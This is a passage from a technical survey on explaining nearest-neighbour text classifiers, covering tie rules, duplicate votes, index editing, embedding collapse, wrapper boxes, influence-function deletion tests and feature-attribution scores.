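To break a tie, a program might prefer the label of the nearest neighbour, drop the furthest neighbour and count again, or pick at random. These rules can give different answers for the same six neighbours, so an explanation of a tied vote has to include the rule. If the program picks at random, the neighbours determine only which labels are possible and how likely each is, so the same question can receive a different label when asked again.

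A text classifier that Jiang and colleagues published in 2023 shows how much a tie rule can affect reported results. It needs no neural network and measures the distance between two texts with gzip, a file compression program. If the texts share many phrases, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one alone, so they count as close. In most experiments, the classifier used the two nearest neighbours (k = 2), which either agree on a label or tie.

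As Opitz points out, the evaluation treated a tie as correct whenever one of the two neighbours had the right label. Nobody can apply that rule to a new text, because it requires knowing the answer. Opitz recalculated the results for random tie-breaking, which at k = 2 is simple:

expected accuracy = (accuracy if every such tie counts as right + accuracy if every such tie counts as wrong) / 2

Average accuracy on the seven datasets fell from 82.0% to 73.0%, and accuracy on 20 Newsgroups fell from 68.5% to 56.3%. Using the closer neighbour's label gave an average of 75.4%. With two neighbours, this is the same as setting k = 1, so the second neighbour doesn't affect the prediction, even though it would appear in a list of neighbours.

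Card and colleagues' weighted vote rarely ties, because two sums of distance-based weights are almost never equal, but a reader can no longer verify the result by counting.

### Texts that vote more than once

In another of Halder and colleagues' examples, the neighbours include duplicates of the same text. Each copy has its own index entry and its own vote. The guarantee still holds, since the neighbours' labels determine the prediction, but the six votes come from fewer than six different texts.

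Suppose the review "Slow start, but the last hour is superb" has these stored texts nearest to it, in order of distance, and k is 5:

| Stored text | Label | Copies in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Slow from beginning to end | negative | 3 |
| Slow, but worth the wait | positive | 1 |
| A superb final hour | positive | 1 |
| Dull first half, brilliant ending | positive | 1 |
| Slow, and it never recovers | negative | 1 |

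The three copies of the first text and the next two texts fill the five places, so the vote is three to two for negative. If the developer removes the extra copies, all five different texts vote, and the result is three to two for positive, even though the review and the encoder are the same.

Whether the copies should count depends on where they came from. Three identical short reviews with low ratings are three pieces of evidence if three people wrote them, but only one if a program loaded the same file three times. The embeddings don't distinguish between these cases, and a list of neighbours does so only if it records each text's origin.

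Two identical texts can also have different labels. They have the same embedding, so they are equally distant from any input. If only one place is left among the k neighbours, the search program has to leave one of them out, and its choice may depend on something irrelevant, such as the order in which they were stored. An exact tie rule therefore has to cover equal distances as well as equal votes.

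The most extreme case of duplication is a test text that is already in the index. Opitz found that the training and test data appeared to be identical in one of the gzip datasets, a collection of Filipino texts, presumably because of a loading error. With k = 1, each test text could retrieve itself, and accuracy was 99.9%. With k = 2 and random tie-breaking, accuracy was 85.1%, so the two neighbours disagreed for about 29% of the texts. Neither figure indicates how well the classifier would do on new texts. Anyone who looked at the neighbours would have noticed the problem immediately, since the first one would have been the input itself.

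### Changing predictions by editing the index

Since the labels are stored in the index, a developer can change the classifier's predictions without retraining it. Correcting the label of a DBpedia text wrongly marked "Plant" affects every later vote that includes that text. With a softmax classifier, the developer would have to correct the label and retrain, without being sure which predictions would change.

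Halder and colleagues tested a more ambitious edit on AG News, which has four labels: World, Sports, Business, and Science and Technology. They first withheld the World articles from both the encoder's training data and the index, so no neighbour could have the label World. Accuracy on the full test set was 0.7073. They then added the World articles to the index without retraining the encoder, and accuracy rose to 0.9168.

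The first figure, 0.7073, is close to the maximum of 0.75 for a classifier that could not predict World, since 1,900 of the 7,600 test articles belong to that class. The classifier labelled about 94% of the other articles correctly. The second figure corresponds to about 1,590 more correct articles. If the classifier still got the same number right in the other three classes, it recognised about 84% of the World articles.

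Training had not required the encoder to place World articles near each other or away from business news. It presumably could do so because BERT had learned much about the language of politics and war before Halder and colleagues trained it on AG News. Adding texts to the index might help much less for a class that differs from the others in a way that BERT represents poorly.

The experiment also provides good evidence that the index affects predictions. The encoder did not change, so the whole improvement came from the stored World articles and their labels. A developer can test how different examples would affect the final vote by changing the index and rerunning the classifier.

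Editing the index does not undo what the encoder has learned. If mislabelled "Plant" texts influenced its training, correcting their labels afterwards does not change the embeddings. Similarly, if a person asks a company to delete a text they wrote, taking it out of the index removes its vote but not any effect it had on the encoder's weights.

### Has the encoder already decided?

Training teaches the encoder to place texts with the same label close together. An obvious objection is that once the encoder has placed a new review among the positive ones, it has in effect already classified the review. On this view, the explanation covers only the vote, which is a trivial last step, and leaves out the decision itself.

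The loss is zero on every possible pair only if any two texts with the same label have a cosine similarity of exactly 1 and any two with different labels have a similarity of 0. The embeddings of all positive reviews would then point in one direction, and those of all negative reviews in another at right angles to it. A new review would be equally similar to every positive review in the index, so the k texts the search returned would be arbitrary, and one average embedding per label could replace the whole index.

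*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) found that as an ordinary classifier continues training, the last-layer embeddings of training items with the same label gather around their average. The network increasingly predicts the label whose average embedding is closest to the input's. If this happens, a softmax classifier and a majority vote over retrieved texts are almost the same procedure.

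Training that explicitly brings together items with the same label seems at least as likely to have this effect. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) analyses a common form of this training, which uses a different loss from Halder and colleagues' squared error, and states that each class often collapses to a single point. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) reports that networks trained this way learn to distinguish subgroups within a class early on, then forget these distinctions as training continues. The length of training may therefore matter a great deal.

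In practice collapse is often incomplete. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, measured it in BERT classifiers for toxic comments and for sentence pairs, using the quantity

NC₁ = (1/C) tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

where C is the number of labels, Σ_W describes how much embeddings vary around their label's average, and Σ_B describes how much these averages vary among themselves. The plus sign marks a generalised inverse, so the formula amounts to dividing the first kind of variation by the second. Full collapse would bring it to 0. Hill and colleagues had expected collapse, because it would have explained another result they were studying, but they found no strong evidence of it within the usual amount of training. They used a softmax classifier, though, and the pair loss might lead to more collapse.

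Even embeddings that seem to have collapsed can retain useful differences. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object merged into five labels, such as "airplane or dog". The embeddings formed five tight clusters, as expected, but the two original classes within each cluster were still slightly apart. They then grouped the embeddings without using the original labels and trained a simple classifier on those groups. This recovered the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy, about as good as normal training on all ten.

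A nearest-neighbour search uses only the order of the distances, so small differences are enough to rank the neighbours. For an airplane in the merged cluster, the search could still retrieve other airplanes. Collapse therefore need not make the neighbours arbitrary, unless it is so complete that the remaining differences are noise.

### Fine labels from an encoder trained on coarse ones

Halder and colleagues have a comparable result for text. Besides its six coarse labels, TREC has about 50 fine ones. The coarse label NUM, for example, has separate fine labels for dates, distances and percentages. They took the encoder trained on the coarse labels, used the fine labels for the vote, and reached an accuracy of 0.846 on this task, known as TREC-50.

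If the embeddings retained only the coarse label, a classifier could do no better than to give all questions with the same coarse label the same fine label. The best choice of fine labels would be right for 123 of the 138 description questions, since these mostly ask for definitions, but for only 16 of the 94 entity questions. Over all six coarse labels, it would be right for 299 of the 500 test questions, an accuracy of about 0.60. The vote's accuracy of 0.846 is far higher, so the encoder must have kept many distinctions that its training labels did not require.

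A question about a distance tends to retrieve other questions about distances, even though training rewarded the encoder equally for placing it next to a question about dates. This is good evidence that the neighbours are not arbitrary, so they give a reader information about how the encoder represented the question.

Experiments with smaller networks are less encouraging. Hanawa and colleagues randomly merged the classes of TREC and AG News into two, trained small BiLSTMs on the merged labels, and checked whether the nearest training text by cosine similarity in the last hidden layer came from the same original class. On TREC, the original classes matched for 75% of correctly classified questions. Comparing the inputs directly, without the network, gave 82%, so training seems to have removed some of the finer distinctions. The hidden-layer figure for AG News was 54%, which is near chance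 when two classes of similar size share a label.

These BiLSTMs had fewer than 30,000 parameters and, unlike BERT, no general training on large amounts of text. The contrast suggests that the fine distinctions in Halder and colleagues' embeddings came mainly from BERT's general training and survived its later training on coarse labels. If so, the distinctions may be weaker with a smaller encoder or after longer training on coarse labels. A developer can check by repeating the TREC-50 test with any finer labels available.

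The TREC-50 result does not address the other half of the objection. Suppose the encoder places a question about a distance in the middle of the NUM region. The classifier may retrieve six questions about distances, which would be a sensible explanation, but it would also have predicted NUM if it had retrieved six questions about dates. The choice of neighbours changes the explanation the reader sees but not the coarse label, which the encoder determined by placing the question in that region.

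This half of the objection is largely correct for an accurate classifier trained in this way. The classifier can reach 97% accuracy on TREC-6 only if the encoder places nearly all questions where most neighbours carry the right label. The vote has more influence near the boundaries between regions, where the neighbours disagree, and after someone has edited the index. When World is added to AG News, for example, the encoder cannot have already classified an article as World news, because it was never trained to recognise that class.

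The objection is also weaker when the encoder has not been trained on the task's labels. The embedding models that El Assadi and colleagues tested are general-purpose, and a developer can use one with an index of labelled texts without further training. As long as those texts were not in the model's training data, the labels affect predictions only through the index. The encoder still determines which texts count as similar, but it has not learned to group them by label.

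## Swapping the last layer for a vote, and testing which training texts a prediction depends on

Halder and colleagues trained an encoder specifically for nearest-neighbour voting, but many organisations already have a classifier with a softmax layer and would rather not train another. In *Wrapper Boxes*, Su, Li and Lease (2023) propose keeping such a network's embeddings and replacing only its last layer with a simpler classifier, which they call a wrapper box. A developer can trace its predictions to particular training texts. Papernot and McDaniel had also added a vote to a finished network, but they collected neighbours at every layer, while a wrapper box uses one embedding per text.

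### Three replacements for the softmax layer

Su and colleagues first trained each network in the usual way. They then ran the training texts through it once more and averaged the vectors from the layer just below the output, which gave one embedding per text. They fitted three classifiers to these embeddings:

- A nearest-neighbour vote with k = 5, in which every neighbour counts equally.
- A decision tree, which applies a series of yes/no tests to single numbers in the embedding. Each series of answers leads to a group of training texts, called a leaf, and the tree predicts the leaf's most common label.
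- A clustering method called L-means, which sorts the training embeddings into as many clusters as there are labels. A new text gets the majority label of the cluster whose average is closest.

In each case a developer can list the training texts behind a prediction. The list explains the wrapper box's prediction but not the original network's, which Su and colleagues do not try to imitate. If a company kept its softmax classifier for predictions and showed users the wrapper box's neighbours, the explanation would be post-hoc again.

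The tests used BART, DeBERTa and Flan-T5 networks on two datasets. ToxiGen contains offensive and harmless statements that GPT-3 wrote and people rated for toxicity. e-SNLI adds human-written explanations to the sentence pairs in SNLI. The table gives the original networks' results in per cent and how much the wrapper boxes changed them, in percentage points. Recall is the share of toxic statements that a classifier labels as toxic.

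| Measure and classifier | BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen accuracy, original network | 80.85 | 82.77 | 81.38 |
| Vote | +0.74 | +0.96 | 0.00 |
| Decision tree | +0.32 | −0.22 | −0.10 |
| Clusters | −0.96 | −0.53 | −0.21 |
| ToxiGen recall, original network | 70.07 | 73.94 | 61.97 |
| Vote | −3.52 | −5.63 | +1.41 |
| Decision tree | −9.86 | −11.87 | −1.05 |
| Clusters | 0.00 | −4.58 | −1.06 |
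| e-SNLI accuracy, original network | 90.28 | 91.75 | 90.85 |
| Vote | +0.11 | −0.77 | −0.62 |
| Decision tree | −0.92 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
| Clusters | −2.82 | −0.84 | −0.12 |

Accuracy hardly changed, but for two of the three networks the vote caught fewer toxic statements. The percentages for DeBERTa imply that the original network flagged 298 statements, of which 210 were toxic, while the vote flagged 257, of which 194 were toxic. The vote's accuracy was higher because it raised 25 fewer false alarms and missed only 16 more toxic statements. A moderator who cares mainly about catching abuse would still consider it the worse classifier. Since the vote flagged 41 fewer statements, it disagreed with the network on at least 41 of the 940 in the test set, and for those the neighbours explain a label that the network did not give.

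Su and colleagues report that DeBERTa's fall in recall is statistically significant (p = 0.007). They use all 940 test statements as the sample, but recall depends only on the 284 toxic ones. With a sample size of 284, the same kind of test gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the fall could be due to chance. The decision tree's drop of 11.87 points is significant with either sample size.

Clustering reduced the training set to two representatives on ToxiGen and three on e-SNLI, usually lowering accuracy by less than one point. With DeBERTa's embeddings, one ToxiGen cluster held 5,154 harmless statements and 26 toxic ones, and the other held 1,671 toxic and 129 harmless. The network had thus separated almost all the toxic training statements from the harmless ones before its last layer, which supports the objection that the encoder largely determines the prediction.

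The clusters are much less useful as explanations. Each representative is an average of embeddings, which people can't read, so the evidence for a harmless label is the 5,180 statements in the cluster. Every other statement assigned to that cluster gets the same list.

Su and colleagues also built wrapper boxes on four larger language models without training those models on the task. On e-SNLI, the vote reached 80.2% with Mistral's embeddings, compared with 71.0% when Mistral answered a prompt. At least part of this gap arises because the vote used labelled examples, which the prompt didn't include. The vote compared texts by the output scores of a logistic regression applied to the embeddings. With two labels, as in ToxiGen, this amounts to one score per statement, so a statement's neighbours are those the regression rates as about equally toxic, whether or not they are about the same thing.

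### The deletion test

A list of neighbours shows which texts voted, but not how firmly the training data support the result. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, proposed a way to measure this: find the smallest set of training texts whose removal before training would have changed the label. (Jain and Wallace are the critics of attention heatmaps. This is a different Yang from the one who studied collapsed embeddings.)

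The test was intended for disputes over a model's decisions. Suppose a program gives a student's essay a poor grade, but would have given a better one if a handful of essays had been left out of its training data. If a teacher can show that those essays were graded wrongly or are irrelevant, that is an argument for overturning the decision.

In one example, a classifier wrongly gave a negative label to a review saying that a film turns its "sex drugs and show tunes plot into something far richer". Removing a single training review, which called another film an "overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", would have made the label positive. The two reviews share a few words but little else, so there is a good case for disregarding the training review.

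Removing every possible set of training texts and retraining each time would take far too long, so Yang and colleagues estimated the effect of each removal with influence functions.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted them to machine learning. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over n training texts. Removing a text z amounts to reducing its weight in that average from 1/n to zero. Koh and Liang calculate how the best parameters respond to a very small change in this weight and assume that the response continues at the same rate all the way to zero:

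θ without z − θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) shows how the loss on z changes as the parameters move. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how the slope of the average loss changes. Its inverse accounts for the resistance of the other texts: if moving the parameters in some direction would greatly raise the loss on them, removing z will not move the parameters far that way. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the classifier's output f for a new text x gives the estimated change in its prediction:

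f without z − f ≈ ∇f(x) · (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

To see how accurate the estimate is, suppose a classifier ignores the text and gives every review the same probability θ of being positive. If the loss is half the squared error, the best θ is the share of positive reviews in the training set. With three positive reviews and two negative ones, θ is 0.6. For a positive review, the gradient is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and H is 1, so the estimated change in θ from removing it is −0.4/5 = −0.08.

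| Positive reviews removed | Estimated θ | θ after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

The estimate for removing one review is close. Adding the separate estimates for two reviews is much less accurate, because each is made as if the other review were still there.

The theory requires a loss with a single lowest point and a model that training has brought to that point. Logistic regression meets these conditions. When Koh and Liang removed images of digits from such a model's training set and retrained it, the actual changes closely matched the estimates. Neural networks usually meet neither condition. Calculating the estimates directly is also impractical for them because H has as many rows and columns as the network has parameters. Researchers therefore use approximations.

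An influential training text need not be a near neighbour of the input. In logistic regression, a training text has more influence if the model fits it badly, and a text with the same label as the input can even lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Koh and Liang found such a case among images of the digit 7. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applied influence functions to language. In that paper, removing a training text with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction, and removing one with a negative score should raise it.

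Koh and Liang argued that influence functions capture the effect of training much more accurately than nearest neighbours do. The advantage is less clear for text classifiers. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) cites work in which simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions.

Yang and colleagues used the estimates to search for a set of training texts whose removal would change a prediction. They calculated how much removing each text should change the predicted probability, sorted the texts by that change, and added up the changes until the total took the probability across the threshold, usually 0.5. A second version updates the parameters as if those texts were gone and looks for a smaller set among them. On film reviews with BERT embeddings, this version proposed a set for 79% of test reviews, and retraining without the set changed the label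 for 72%. On student essays, it succeeded for only 8%.

### Why more than k texts must go

With a nearest-neighbour vote, there is no need to estimate which training texts a prediction depends on, because a program can delete texts from the index and count the votes again. Deleting the k nearest neighbours may not change the prediction, since the next closest text replaces each deleted one and often has the same label.

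Suppose k is 3 and the stored reviews nearest to a new one are, in order of distance:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | positive | positive | negative | positive | positive | positive | negative |

The vote is two to one for positive. Su and colleagues' procedure deletes the nearest text that carries the predicted label, counts the votes again, and repeats this until the prediction changes:

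| Deleted | Three nearest that remain | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 positive, 2 positive, 3 negative | positive |
| 1 | 2 positive, 3 negative, 4 positive | positive |
| 1, 2 | 3 negative, 4 positive, 5 positive | positive |
| 1, 2, 4 | 3 negative, 5 positive, 6 positive | positive |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 negative, 6 positive, 7 negative | negative |

Four texts have to go, although only three ever vote at once. With two labels and an odd k, the smallest number of deletions is

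a − (k − 1)/2

where a is the number of texts with the predicted label that lie closer than the opposing text that would complete a majority. Here the second negative review completes it, and five positive reviews lie closer, so the answer is 5 − 1 = 4. Any four of those five would do, so the set is not unique. With three or more labels, the procedure still changes the prediction but may not find the smallest set.

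*Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) uses the fact that after n texts are deleted from the index, every voter must come from the original k + n nearest texts, so the rest of the index can be ignored. With k = 3, a program needs to look at only five texts to find out whether an attacker who had planted two texts could have decided the vote.

Changing labels has a much larger effect than deleting texts. In the example, relabelling either of the two positive neighbours makes the prediction negative. With k = 5 and two labels, relabelling three neighbours is always enough to change the result, however many deletions it would take. So a prediction can be robust to missing texts and still depend on a few annotators' judgements.

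### Perfect scores and what they mean

Su and colleagues ran the deletion test on DeBERTa's embeddings. They compared the vote with Yang and colleagues' first search, which they applied to a logistic regression on the same embeddings.

| Result | ToxiGen, vote | ToxiGen, influence functions | e-SNLI, vote | e-SNLI, influence functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs with a proposed set | 100% | 27.45% | 100% | 89.83% |
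| Inputs whose label changed after removal | 100% | 27.13% | 100% | 0.39% |
| Median size of the successful sets | 211 | 51 | 77.5 | 76,446.5 |

The vote's success rate is 100% because the procedure keeps deleting training texts and recounting the votes until the label changes, which always happens if the index holds enough texts with another label. The result shows that the effect of a deletion on the vote can be calculated exactly, which took less than a second per input on e-SNLI. It does not show that the vote depends on its training texts more than logistic regression does.

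Influence functions gave poor results on the two datasets for different reasons. On ToxiGen, the search usually returned no set, which Su and colleagues suspect is due to the imbalance between harmless and toxic statements. The sets it did return were almost always right. On e-SNLI, the search returned sets for most inputs, but nearly all of them were wrong. It was designed for two labels and a probability threshold, and e-SNLI has three labels. The 0.39% figure is therefore weak evidence against influence functions in general, and a version designed for several labels might do much better.

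The medians are not comparable either, because the vote's median covers all inputs, while the influence-function median on ToxiGen covers only the quarter of inputs for which the search succeeded, which were probably the easier ones.

ToxiGen has two labels and k was 5, so the vote's median of 211 gives a = 213 in the formula above. For a typical statement, 213 training statements with the predicted label were closer than the third-closest one with the opposite label. Most predictions were therefore deep inside a region of the embedding space with one label. A reader who saw only five neighbours could not have known this. Predictions this deep inside a region are robust, but they are hard to dispute by Yang and colleagues' method because the objector would typically have to discredit 211 statements.

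The decision tree did poorly on the test, with success rates of 12% on ToxiGen and 3% on e-SNLI, because the search considered only the texts in the relevant leaf. The search always succeeded with clusters, but on e-SNLI it had to remove a median of 140,523 sentence pairs.

### Deleted texts have already shaped the encoder

The main limit of the test, which Su and colleagues acknowledge, is that they trained the encoder on all the texts and did not retrain it after deleting some. In the example with seven reviews, an encoder trained without reviews 1, 2, 4 and 5 might place the new review elsewhere, where its neighbours could be quite different. The number of texts that would have to be missing from the start to change the prediction could therefore be smaller or larger than four.

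The test therefore shows a developer exactly what will happen after an edit to the index, but not how the system would have treated a person if a company had never collected certain texts. Yang and colleagues also kept their embeddings fixed, but took them from a BERT model that had not been trained on the task. The deleted texts had affected only the logistic regression, so retraining it removed their effect entirely. A nearest-neighbour vote on a general-purpose encoder would have the same advantage.

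Measuring a text's effect on the encoder itself requires either retraining the network or applying influence functions to all of it. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested how well the second option works for small GPT-2-type language models. They trained one model on the full data and another without all the sentences they could find that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact. For test items that only the first model got right, they checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence came from the removed group.

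For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the highest-scoring sentences had the property in question. The figure was at most 35% for facts and at most 30% for words such as "himself", for which an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". Sindlinger and colleagues conclude that the highest-scoring sentences are relevant on average but often lack the property. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that, according to several recent studies of language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting data. A person disputing a decision would need firmer evidence than these estimates.

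### How much a reader can take in

Showing all the neighbours is a complete account of a vote, but someone has to read them. Multiplying the k that Halder and colleagues selected for each dataset by the average length of its texts gives the size of a full explanation:

| Dataset | k | Average words per text | Words to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-6 | 6 | 11 | 66 |
| AG News | 11 | 37 | 407 |
| DBpedia | 13 | 49 | 637 |
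| IMDB | 21 | 190 | 3,990 |
| Yelp | 95 | 136 | 12,920 |

The explanation for a TREC-6 question is a short paragraph, but for a Yelp review it is about 13,000 words, so checking one star rating takes most of an hour of reading.

Su and colleagues describe a trade-off between accuracy, faithfulness and simplicity. If a developer lets many texts vote and shows them all, the prediction is accurate and the explanation is faithful but long. Showing only some of these texts keeps the accuracy and shortens the explanation, but leaves out part of what produced the label. Letting fewer texts vote makes it possible to show them all, but may reduce accuracy.

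Using fewer neighbours (a smaller k) may reduce accuracy only slightly. Su and colleagues found similar results for k between 1 and 9 in early experiments. Halder and colleagues tried values from 1 to 100 and chose the k with the best accuracy on held-out texts, so even a tiny improvement could lead them to use dozens more neighbours. A developer who cares about explanations could instead choose the smallest k whose accuracy is within, say, half a percentage point of the best.

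If the system shows only the nearest of the neighbours that voted, the explanation can contradict the prediction. One ToxiGen statement was that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. The vote labelled it harmless, but the nearest statement, which made nearly the same point about society, was labelled harmful. A user who saw only that neighbour would reasonably conclude that the system had made a mistake.

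Su and colleagues suggest choosing neighbours whose majority label matches the prediction. This avoids the contradiction but, like Papernot and McDaniel's selection of basketball players, can hide neighbours with a different label.

Showing only enough votes to settle the result still leaves the user too much to read. With k = 95, 48 votes for one label are a majority, and 48 average Yelp reviews total more than 6,500 words. A better compromise might be to print the full count, for example 52 votes for four stars, 31 for five and 12 for three, along with two reviews for each rating. The user could see in seconds how close the vote was, but would have to trust the count and wouldn't notice any duplicates or wrong labels among the other 89 reviews.

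## Why these neighbours: explaining similarity in terms of words

A list of neighbours shows which stored texts produced a label, but not what in the input made the classifier retrieve them. Suppose the film review now ends with a rating, "Slow start, but the last hour is superb. 7/10", and a vote with k = 3 labels it positive because of these neighbours:

| Neighbour | Label |
|---|---|
| Dull first half, brilliant ending. 7/10 | positive |
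| Takes its time, but the finale is wonderful. 7/10 | positive |
| Weak opening, terrific last act. 7/10 | positive |

All three neighbours turn from criticism to praise and contain the rating "7/10". The encoder could have retrieved them by recognising the turn to praise or by mostly matching the string "7/10". If it mostly matches the string, the classifier would probably also label "The critics say 7/10, but I walked out" as positive.

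Ratings such as this were the real shortcut on which Bastings and colleagues modelled their planted ones.

A developer who suspects that the rating explains the similarity can delete it and search again, or look at the reviews ranked just below the listed neighbours. If a negative review containing "7/10" is closer to the input than a positive review that turns to praise without giving a rating, the rating probably matters more than the praise. But someone has to notice the rating before trying either check.

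### Sufficient reasons and smallest edits

Barceló and colleagues define two kinds of explanation that refer to the input's features instead of the stored items. A sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation, is a set of features whose values guarantee the label. If f is the classifier, the set X is a sufficient reason for the input x when

f(y) = f(x) for every input y that has the same values as x on the features in X

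The set of all features is always a sufficient reason but is uninformative, so the aim is to find a smaller one. A sufficient reason is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and minimum if no other sufficient reason has fewer features. The second kind, a counterfactual explanation, is an input with a different label, ideally the closest one to x.

For example, suppose that each review has only two features, its number of words of praise and the rating it mentions, and that k = 1. The new review is (4, 7), and the index holds a positive review a at (9, 7) and one negative review c. With ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the new review x is closer to a than to c when

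(a − c) · x > ½ (a − c) · (a + c)

The boundary is a straight line halfway between the two stored reviews. The table shows what happens for two possible negative reviews:

| Negative review | Label is positive when | Minimum sufficient reason | Closest point on the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4 × praise + 3 × rating > 32 | praise and rating together | (3.2, 6.4) |
| (9, 1) | rating > 4 | rating alone | (4, 4) |

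In both rows, the nearest neighbour is the same positive review at a distance of 5. Removing two words of praise would make the label negative in the first row, but no change in the amount of praise could do so in the second. This difference is entirely due to a stored review that did not vote, so a list of the neighbours that voted cannot show it.

How hard it is to compute these explanations depends on the distance measure and on k. Manhattan distance adds up the differences between two items feature by feature, and Hamming distance counts the yes/no features on which they differ. In the next table, "fast" means that, for a fixed k, an algorithm can compute the explanation in time that grows polynomially with the data, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

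| Distance | Closest counterfactual | Minimal sufficient reason, k = 1 | Minimal sufficient reason, k ≥ 3 | Minimum sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| Manhattan | hard | fast | hard | hard |
| Hamming | hard | fast | hard | hard |

Euclidean distance is easier because the boundary between any two stored items is flat. The inputs with a given label therefore form a collection of flat-sided regions, which standard optimisation methods can search one at a time. But with n stored items, there can be up to n²ᵏ regions. For 5,452 items and k = 5, that bound is above 10³⁷, so an algorithm that is "fast" in this sense can still be useless in practice. Barceló and colleagues also give theoretical evidence that the steep growth with k is unavoidable for counterfactuals.

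The experiments use k = 1 and show that explanations can be computed in practice with hundreds of features and up to about a thousand stored items, even for some of the hard problems. In one example, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 made the classifier label it a 9.

### What carries over to embeddings

Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance select the same neighbours if the stored embeddings all have length one, so the Euclidean results also apply to a vote by cosine similarity. But the features are the 768 numbers of the embedding, so a sufficient reason might consist of positions 14, 92 and 511, which would mean nothing to a reader. The closest counterfactual might be a vector that is not the embedding of any text.

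Both explanations can be defined over words instead, for instance by looking for the fewest words that guarantee the label whatever the other words are. But the classifier f then includes the encoder, so its boundaries are no longer flat and the fast algorithms do not apply. A 20-word review has about a million subsets of words, and checking one exactly would mean trying every possible replacement for the remaining words.

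### Rewriting the vote as a network

Another approach is to give each feature a score for its contribution. Since the vote has no useful gradients, *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* replaces it with a network whose output changes gradually but always favours the same label. With two labels and an odd k, a label wins once it has q = (k + 1)/2 votes. The network finds the winner in three layers:

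zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (x − mᵢⱼ)

hⱼ = the q-th largest zᵢⱼ over all positive items i

g(x) = the q-th smallest hⱼ over all negative items j

Here uᵢ is a positive stored item, uⱼ a negative one, and mᵢⱼ the point midway between them. Multiplying out the first line shows that zᵢⱼ is the squared distance from x to the negative item minus the squared distance to the positive one. The whole network therefore computes

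g(x) = d(x, q-th nearest negative item)² − d(x, q-th nearest positive item)²

If g is above zero, the positive items reach q votes first. In the example with the negative review at (1, 1), g is 45 − 25 = 20.

The paper then divides g among the features using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers in shares. It spreads g evenly over several pairs of positive and negative items near the q-th. Within each pair, it multiplies two vectors number by number:

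(x − η mᵢⱼ) × 2(uᵢ − uⱼ)

The setting η lies between 0 and 1. With η = 1, the scores in the example are −16 for praise and 36 for the rating, which add up to g. Praise counts against the positive label because the new review has 4 words of praise, which is closer to the negative review's 1 than to the positive review's 9. If the negative review is at (9, 1) instead, praise gets 0 and the rating still gets 36, so the scores reflect the difference that was missing from the neighbour list.

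The paper recommends η = 0.8 for nearest-neighbour votes, and with this value the scores may not add up to g. Like the baseline in integrated gradients, η affects the explanation but is not part of the classifier.

The paper tests the scores by removing features in order of importance, filling the gaps with plausible values, and recording how soon the label flips. Results range from −1 to 1, and lower is better. The new method beat both SHAP and removing features one at a time on nine of eleven datasets. On chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia it scored 0.189, compared with 0.850 for SHAP and 0.880 for single removals. Removing a single pixel rarely changes a vote, which probably explains much of that gap, and SHAP was run with only ten random orders of removal. The new method also needs little computation, about as much as running the classifier twice.

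*Beyond single-model XAI* (Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler score that needs no network. For each feature, the score is the input's average distance from the nearest items of the other class minus its average distance from the nearest items of the predicted class. With the negative review at (1, 1) and absolute differences, praise gets 3 − 5 = −2 and the rating gets 6 − 0 = 6, before a final rescaling. With squared differences, the scores would be −16 and 36, the same as the network's scores for η = 1. The two methods are therefore similar, and the network mainly adds a justification for comparing the classes this way.

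Vascotto and colleagues tested whether their scores stay similar when the input changes slightly but keeps its label. Across five tabular datasets, such as census records, the nearest-neighbour explanations were on average less stable than those for random forests or neural networks. A small change in the input can bring in different neighbours, and a faithful explanation would then have to change too, so the lower stability may not be a fault in the score.

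Neither paper tested texts. On embeddings, both methods would score 768 unnamed positions. A developer could put the rewritten vote on top of the encoder and pass relevance back through both to the words, since versions of LRP exist for transformers. Deleting each word in turn and measuring the change in g would be simpler. Wallace and colleagues' conformity score is zero when the neighbours' labels stay the same, whereas g would also reflect smaller shifts. But deleting words can still produce texts unlike any the encoder was trained on.

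### Which word pairs make two texts similar

For embeddings of length one, the squared distance between two texts is 2 − 2cos, so the margin becomes

g(x) = 2 [cos(x, p) − cos(x, n)]

where p and n are the q-th nearest positive and negative texts. Explaining the vote in words then means explaining two similarities and subtracting one from the other.

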